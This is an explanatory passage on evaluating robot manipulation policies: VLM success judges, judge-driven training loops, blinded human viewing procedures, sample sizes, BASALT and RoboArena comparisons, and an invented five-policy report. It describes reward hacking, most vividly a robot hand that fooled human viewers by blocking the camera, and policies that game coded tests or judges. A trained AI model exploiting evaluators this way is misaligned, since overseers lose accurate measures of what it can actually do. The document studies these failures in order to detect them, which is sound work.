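Coded tests need exact object positions, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. An easier alternative is to check the robot's own joints and gripper, but these readings can look right when the object is in the wrong place. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) builds a collection of simulated episodes where this happens. Many researchers instead give a video and the instruction to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and ask it whether the robot succeeded.

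Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77.

One of the sources contains only failures, 30 scripted kitchen episodes on a real robot, so it directly measures how often a judge passes a failed rollout. This is how six of the judges did:

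| Judge | Average balanced accuracy | Failed kitchen episodes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 47% |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 70% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 100% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0% |

RoboFAC-7B caught every failure because it labels nearly every episode a failure. On episodes from another source, it rejected 28 of 30 successes. RoboReward-8B, a model built to provide robot rewards, labeled all 30 failures as successes. These figures are rough because there were only 30 episodes. In a separate run, Gemini 3 Flash passed 43% instead of 60%.

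The judges did well when the video showed which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact. On assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B and found that it often identified a problem but still passed the attempt. In one episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Cropping the video to the important region raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

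The best judge in this test dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better. Training on the right robot also seems to help a lot. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on 52,598 episode records, and it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes from one model of robot arm, at about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts. It is less clear whether this result holds for other robots. In *FailBench*, Guardian scored 0.85 and 0.74 on the two sources made by its own developers but averaged only 0.60 on the other eleven that contain both successes and failures.

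A judge's errors distort success rates in a predictable way:

reported rate = true rate × share of successes passed + (1 − true rate) × share of failures passed

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes and 36% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time then gets a reported rate of 47%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time gets 68%. The reported rates are in the right order, but the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 22. The true rate can be calculated from the reported rate and the judge's two error rates, provided those error rates are the same for every policy. That assumption fails when a policy has trained on the judge's verdicts.

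### When the judge is also the reward

Consider a simple way to train on a judge's verdicts, which is to run the policy, keep the rollouts that the judge passes, clone them and repeat. Say that at the start 20% of rollouts succeed, 10% are near misses that look like successes on video, and 70% are obvious failures. The judge passes 90% of the successes, 90% of the near misses and 10% of the obvious failures. If cloning reproduces the kept rollouts perfectly, the following happens (all figures are percentages):

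| Round | True successes | Near misses | Obvious failures | Judge's success rate | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 10 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| 1 | 53 | 26 | 21 | 74 | 55 |
| 2 | 65 | 32 | 3 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 66 | 33 | under 1 | 90 | 89 |

Using the judge more than triples true success here, but the near misses remain because the judge can't distinguish them from successes. Although the judge doesn't change, its balanced accuracy falls from 0.85 to about 0.5 after three rounds, because the failures it could detect are gone. Someone who measured the judge's accuracy before training and then used it to grade the final policy would report a success rate of 90% instead of 66%.

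Real training can go better or worse than this. If near misses are easier to produce than successes, reinforcement learning may favour them, as it did with the earlier robot that put its gripper between the camera and the object. When Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer, wrong-drawer failures, another kind of near miss, became more common along with successes.

Grading the policy with something other than the training judge at least makes the problem visible. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trains robots with a video-language model as the only source of reward. It grades them with the simulator's success test, or with measured criteria on real robots, and doesn't use those results in training. It typically runs 20 episodes per evaluation in simulation and 10 on a real robot, so the intervals around its individual success rates are wide. It also counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the criterion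 at any moment, so briefly lifting an object is enough.

Errors in a coded test matter more when the test is also used as a training signal. Rewarding a policy whenever the test passes gives it an incentive to send the open command while it holds the mouse in mid-air, because the command ends the episode as a success before the policy has put the mouse down. Learning only from demonstrations creates no particular incentive to do this.

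## Watching rollouts

A coded success test covers only the conditions its programmer thought of. A person watching the rollouts can also notice failures that nobody expected. Henderson and colleagues found this way that their Swimmer was curling up instead of swimming. But researchers may choose flattering clips, viewers may want a particular method to win, and a rare failure may not appear in the few rollouts that anyone watches.

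### A viewing procedure

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend ways to make tests on physical robots fairer, and most of their advice also applies to recorded rollouts. With a few additions to catch exploited rewards, it gives this procedure:

1. Before anyone watches, write down what counts as success and a fixed list of failure categories.
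2. Draw rollouts at random from all the recorded ones.
3. Add the rollouts with the highest and lowest returns, and keep them separate from the random sample.
4. Hide which method produced each rollout, and shuffle the order.
5. Show every rollout from at least two camera angles.
6. Have at least two people label each rollout independently, and measure how well they agree.

Success needs to be defined carefully. Three of the paper's authors watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, move the cup around above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tip it over. Two of them called this a failure and the third called it a success. They suggest a better definition, which requires the robot to pick up the cup, pour all the ice into the sink and put the cup back without tipping it over. They also recommend that one person write the definition and another apply it, because this makes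 gaps easier to notice.

Watching the rollouts with extreme returns can reveal exploits, such as an arm spinning on the spot in the rollout with the highest learned return. These rollouts don't belong in the failure rate because they aren't a random sample. If 3 of 59 random rollouts fail, the rate is 5%, but adding the ten worst rollouts would raise it to 13 of 69, or 19%.

On a real robot, the method has to be hidden from the operator. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies, ran every policy in random order on one starting arrangement of objects before moving on to the next arrangement. The operator didn't know which policy was running. Alternating this way also spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention about equally across the policies. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) uses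 much the same design.

Matching the starting arrangements matters because they can affect the result more than the policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies on the same five arrangements. Overall, the policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time, but both always succeeded on three of the arrangements and mostly failed on another. If each policy had faced a different mix, either could have looked far better than the other. Repeating the same arrangements also revealed a change in the lab. One policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on four of the arrangements, but it failed all eight trials after the room was reorganised.

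Fixed categories show where a policy leaves a task unfinished. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had an evaluator fill in a form while two robot arms flipped a pancake and served it on a plate:

| Stage | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up both spatulas | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Picked up the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
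| Completed the task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

Policy C flips the pancake every time but then usually fails to pick it up, so its success rate of 17% makes it look much less capable than it is. In another test, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. They succeeded 13 and 14 times out of 20, which is no real difference. But the first policy's failures were usually due to not grasping the bar or dropping it, while the second picked up the bar every time and sometimes took it to the wrong place. Improving the two policies would therefore require work on different things.

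### How many rollouts to watch

If a failure occurs in a share p of rollouts, the chance that n random rollouts all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure that occurs in 5% of rollouts, this gives 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so one has to watch 59 rollouts. Someone who watches only ten has a 40% chance of seeing the failure.

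| Failure occurs in | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20% of rollouts | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 59 rollouts contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, which is still high for a robot that handles hot drinks. This calculation assumes that the viewer recognises every failure. A viewer who misses one failure in five needs 74 rollouts to reach the same bound. As with success rates, the result holds only for the conditions sampled.

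How long watching takes depends on the task. Fifty-nine full episodes of Hopper last less than eight minutes, while 59 rollouts of a 12-minute task take almost 12 hours. For failures as rare as one in a thousand, watching random rollouts is hardly practical. It makes more sense to have a program flag unusual rollouts, such as those with high contact forces, for a person to watch.

### Agreement between viewers

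The share of rollouts on which two viewers agree can be misleading when most rollouts end the same way. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two viewers each label 90% of rollouts as successes and agree on 86%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, which is poor. Out of 100 rollouts, 17 are labelled failures by at least one viewer, but only 3 by both. If each viewer had labelled half the rollouts as successes, the same 86% agreement would give a κ of 0.72.

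This also applies to automatic graders, which researchers use because grading by hand is slow. *ScaleEvals* (2026), from NVIDIA, has robots attempt one task after another without anyone resetting the scene, and uses a vision-language model to grade the results. The model's grades matched people's 90.7% of the time, and the system cut active human labour by 98% over more than 3,000 rollouts. On tasks where nine rollouts in ten fail, a grader that marked every rollout a failure would match people's grades about as often. The NVIDIA grader evidently does better than that, because its scores for five policies correlated at 0.94 with those from a separate manual evaluation.

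Having only one person judge each rollout, as Zhou and colleagues did in *The Imitator Game*, takes less work, but it leaves no way to measure agreement between judges directly.

### The robot hand that fooled its viewers

Viewers can all agree and still be wrong. The best-known example is the robot hand mentioned earlier, from the work of Christiano and colleagues, which was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI described it in its post about their method of learning a reward from human comparisons.

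The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object. On the screen, the hand covered the object as it would in a real grasp, so the viewers thought the robot was holding it. They preferred these clips, so the learned reward for the movement rose and training made it more common. The policy could learn this without any notion of a viewer.

This is so hard to notice because of the geometry. Suppose the object is 1 metre from the camera, and the hand is on the same line of sight but only 70 centimetres away. In the image, the hand appears exactly in front of the object. The main sign that something is wrong is that the hand looks 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as large as it would at the object's distance, which doesn't help a viewer who doesn't know how large it should look. A second camera at the side would show the 30-centimetre gap.

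According to OpenAI, the white lines the researchers added to the scene addressed "this particular problem". The lines would not help viewers tell a firm grip from a loose one, or notice a failure out of sight, like the dropped banana in Xu and Denil's experiment.

Most of the viewing procedure would not have caught this. Fifty-nine random rollouts from the same camera would have shown 59 apparent grasps, and blinded viewers would have agreed about nearly all of them. Viewers need information that the original judges didn't have, such as another camera angle, a contact sensor, or a requirement that the robot lift the object. It's also better to keep one camera angle out of training and use it only for the final evaluation, because a policy trained on judgements from two cameras may eventually find a position that looks right from both, though this is much harder.

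Human judgement can work very well when the camera shows everything that matters. OpenAI's post also describes a simulated Hopper, which moves in a flat plane, so a side view shows all of its movement. It learned a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing their own reward function for a backflip, and the result was much less elegant.

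### Minecraft tasks without a reward

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 relied on human viewers for the whole evaluation. Teams built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft, using recordings of human players and any other method they liked. The organisers supplied no reward function. This is how they described the tasks in 2022, slightly shortened:

| Task | What the agent should do | Time limit |
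|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave without digging down to it, and end the episode inside | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then end the episode with a scenic view of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate next to a village house and put at least two animals of one kind in it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village without harming it, then turn slowly to show the house | 12 minutes |

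A program could easily check whether there is flowing water, but hardly whether the view is scenic.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the evaluation. A judge saw videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same Minecraft world, and decided which had done better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these decisions into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger if the result is surprising or the estimates are uncertain. To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled each score and took the average:

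rescaled score = (score − mean) / max(standard deviation, 1)

The minimum of 1 stops tiny differences from counting for a lot when all the agents are about equally bad. Without it, dividing by a standard deviation of 0.2 would turn a lead of 0.1 into a lead of 0.5.

The 2021 competition needed thousands of comparisons for a reasonably stable ranking. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, far ahead of the fourth at 0.05, but Shah and colleagues thought another round of judging might have put those three in a different order. An interim leaderboard based on fewer comparisons had ranked the teams completely differently. The winning agent's average also came largely from one task, waterfalls, where it scored 2.81. On the other three tasks it was only slightly ahead of a behavioural cloning baseline.

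*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 online workers for 2022. The workers had to pass a test of Minecraft knowledge and give a written reason for each choice. The organisers removed 417 low-quality answers and found the written reasons very helpful in spotting them. Judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the task, compared with about 80% the year before. The agents had improved and the judges had changed, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the drop.

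On the final scale, two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best agent 0.73, the cloning baseline −0.32 and an agent acting at random −1.35. These scores only rank the players against each other. They don't show how often the best agent finished a house, and they aren't comparable with scores from 2021.

The judges' answers to more specific questions are more useful here. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which publishes the competition's data, reports that the winning agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players but did much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. A test that only checked for a waterfall would have missed this. In FindCave, the same agent searched sensibly in places likely to have caves but often didn't find one, so its cave detector may be at fault. The 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours of human work, or more than five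 minutes each.

The data also include a weak success test. The human demonstrations have a 95% "success" rate, but this counts every episode that the player ended deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, so a player who gave up and ended the episode in an open field would count as having found a cave.

One of the top 2021 teams trained a reward model on preference labels it generated by rule, because it didn't have time to collect human judgements. The rules ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training with it didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour, and the team left it out of its entry. A network can predict such labels fairly well by recognising human play, without learning to recognise a cave.

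Viewers who don't know which agent they are watching can't tell where its good behaviour comes from. The 2022 winner found animals and flat ground with trained detectors but built its houses with hand-written scripts. Scripts are fine if the aim is a finished house, but the agent's high rank is poor evidence that it learned from people how to build.

### Blind comparisons of robot policies

Robot researchers have recently adopted the same approach. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) made 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies at seven universities. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies, and an evaluator arranged a scene, made up a task and ran both without knowing which was which. The evaluator then scored each rollout's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better policy and explained the choice in writing.

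To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 rollouts in total, and the researchers ranked all seven policies by average progress. The ranking from blind comparisons matched this reference ranking much better than a conventional evaluation with 17 standard tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The test somewhat favours the comparisons, because they used the same tasks as the reference and supplied two of every seven rollouts in it.

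Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently. These preferences are useful, and Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting them alongside progress scores. But a policy can be preferred for how it moves even when neither policy has finished the task.

*RobotArena ∞* (2025) instead collected blind preferences on pairs of simulated videos, so it didn't need a robot at every site. It asked people for written reasons, as the BASALT organisers did, and found that this made people's judgements more accurate.

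The largest of these evaluations is RoboColosseum. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, report 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, over 41 days in September and October 2026. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The evaluators recorded preferences, but the main ranking uses whether each robot succeeded:

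P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty of the task − ability of the policy))

A policy succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 12% of the time when its ability is 2 lower. If both robots succeed, that suggests the task was easy, and if both fail, that it was hard. A ranking based only on wins and losses would treat both cases as draws.

The results show that a model can outperform others and still fail most tasks. Among the vision-language-action models, MolmoAct2 did best in all six task categories, with an expected score of 58% to 77% against an average opponent (counting draws as half a win). Yet it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks, and no other model exceeded 13% in any category. The general models made more progress than the robot models in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less in 265, but they also failed most of the time.

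A second part of the study gave each vision-language-action model 100 demonstrations per task and recorded which stages it reached. One task was closing a laptop. MolmoAct2 got the lid at least nearly closed in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed in only 7, so it had a progress score of 80% and a success rate of 28%. The policy π0.5 got it at least nearly closed every time and fully closed in 17 trials. G0.5 always touched the lid and started to lower it, but in 24 trials it did not get the lid halfway down. On a humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks, though average progress ranged from 13% to 23%.

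Even thousands of comparisons don't settle every ranking. Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the sites into two halves and ranked the models separately on each. For two of the robots, the halves agreed on the order of about 85% of model pairs. For a cheap arm called SO-101, they agreed on 59%, while unrelated rankings would agree on about half. Reaching 90% average agreement with the full ranking took roughly 1,100 comparisons, and reaching 95% took almost 4,800. Choosing the most uncertain pairs for the next trial cut the number needed for 90% to between 400 and 500, which matters because the project employs up to 30 full-time robot operators.

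### Choosing which clips to show

Nobody can watch every rollout in full, so some researchers have tried to select the moments that are most informative about a policy. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes the best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018. It uses the agent's Q-values, which are estimates of the return the agent would get after taking a particular action. The importance of a state is

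importance = highest Q-value of any action − lowest Q-value of any action

Suppose a robot carries a mug across an empty table, and its best and worst actions have Q-values of 9.0 and 8.8, for an importance of 0.2. At the edge of the rack, where a wrong move would knock the mug over, the values might be 9.0 and 2.0, for an importance of 7. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of clips and replaces the least important one when it reaches a more important state. This can fill the summary with nearly identical scenes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

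This is a sensible way to explain a good agent, but it is poorly suited to finding unfinished tasks because the Q-values depend on the reward the agent trained on. In the earlier feeding robot example, the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth. The Q-values don't stand out at the mouth, so they give the algorithm little basis for selecting the moment when the robot should have stopped. The method also can't be applied directly to ordinary cloned policies, because they have no Q-values.

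*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the further objection that such measures tend to select extreme behaviour in situations where the agent could do very badly. A viewer would see many narrow escapes and few ordinary moments, such as a robot hovering until time runs out.

Summaries can also make unequal agents look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents often find the same states important and act similarly in them, even if one is much better overall. It proposes showing the situations where the two policies disagree. This is probably better for choosing between two checkpoints of a robot policy, but the clips won't show a mistake that both policies make.

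Other methods select clips by several criteria. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested summaries made of five-second highlights from a video game. It removed the level, points, lives and remaining moves from the screen so that they wouldn't influence viewers. For the same reason, people who judge rollouts shouldn't see the return.

The best selection also depends on how people draw conclusions from what they see. Someone who watches a robot might try to work out its goal or expect it to do the same thing again in similar situations. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), simulated viewers of both types were better at reconstructing a policy from a summary when the selection method assumed their type.

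Selected clips are useful for understanding a failure, but a random sample is needed to find out how common it is. If three of the ten clips in a summary show failures, the true failure rate could be 30% or 0.3%.

### One report with four measures

The invented report below covers five policies on the mug and dish rack task. Within each row, every measure uses the same 60 random rollouts. The learned return is relative to the expert's. Viewers watched the rollouts from two angles without knowing the scores.

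| Policy | Learned return | Benchmark return (normalised) | Passed the coded test | Viewers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 55 | 55 in the rack, 5 dropped |
| B | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0 | 57 held above the rack, 3 dropped |
| C | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0 | 60 dropped, with the gripper open and drawn back |
| D | 0.97 | 0.96 | 54 | 36 in the rack, 18 still in the gripper, 6 dropped |
| E | 0.70 | 0.80 | 27 | 54 in the rack, 6 dropped |

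Policy B controls the hovering robot. Its benchmark return is high, but both the coded test and the viewers' judgments show that it never finishes, so the benchmark reward is too high for an unfinished task. Its learned return is low, as it should be, but perhaps only because the gripper is closed.

Policy C earns a higher learned return than the expert but does badly on everything else. It exploits a flaw in the learned reward, which probably depends on the gripper and ignores the mug. More training on the same reward would not help. The researchers should add comparisons or demonstrations in which an open gripper goes with a dropped mug.

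Policy D looks almost as good as A on the three automatic measures alone, but the viewers found 18 rollouts in which the mug was still in the gripper when the episode ended. The coded test probably checks for the command to open the gripper, as in the earlier example with the computer mouse, and ends the episode too soon. The researchers should fix the test and rerun all five policies, because the error may have affected the others too.

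For policy E, the viewers counted twice as many successes as the test did. The robot may be using a neighbouring slot in the rack, which the owner wouldn't mind but which doesn't count as a success under the test or the benchmark reward. But the viewers could be wrong, as they were about the robot hand. Before changing the test, someone should look at the 27 disputed rollouts from a third angle or check the mug's recorded position.

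By every measure, policy A usually finishes the task. The measures can't show whether it learned this from the demonstrations, since a policy trained on an empty learned reward could produce the same row. To find out, the researchers would have to train a sixth policy with a constant reward and run it through the same 60 rollouts.
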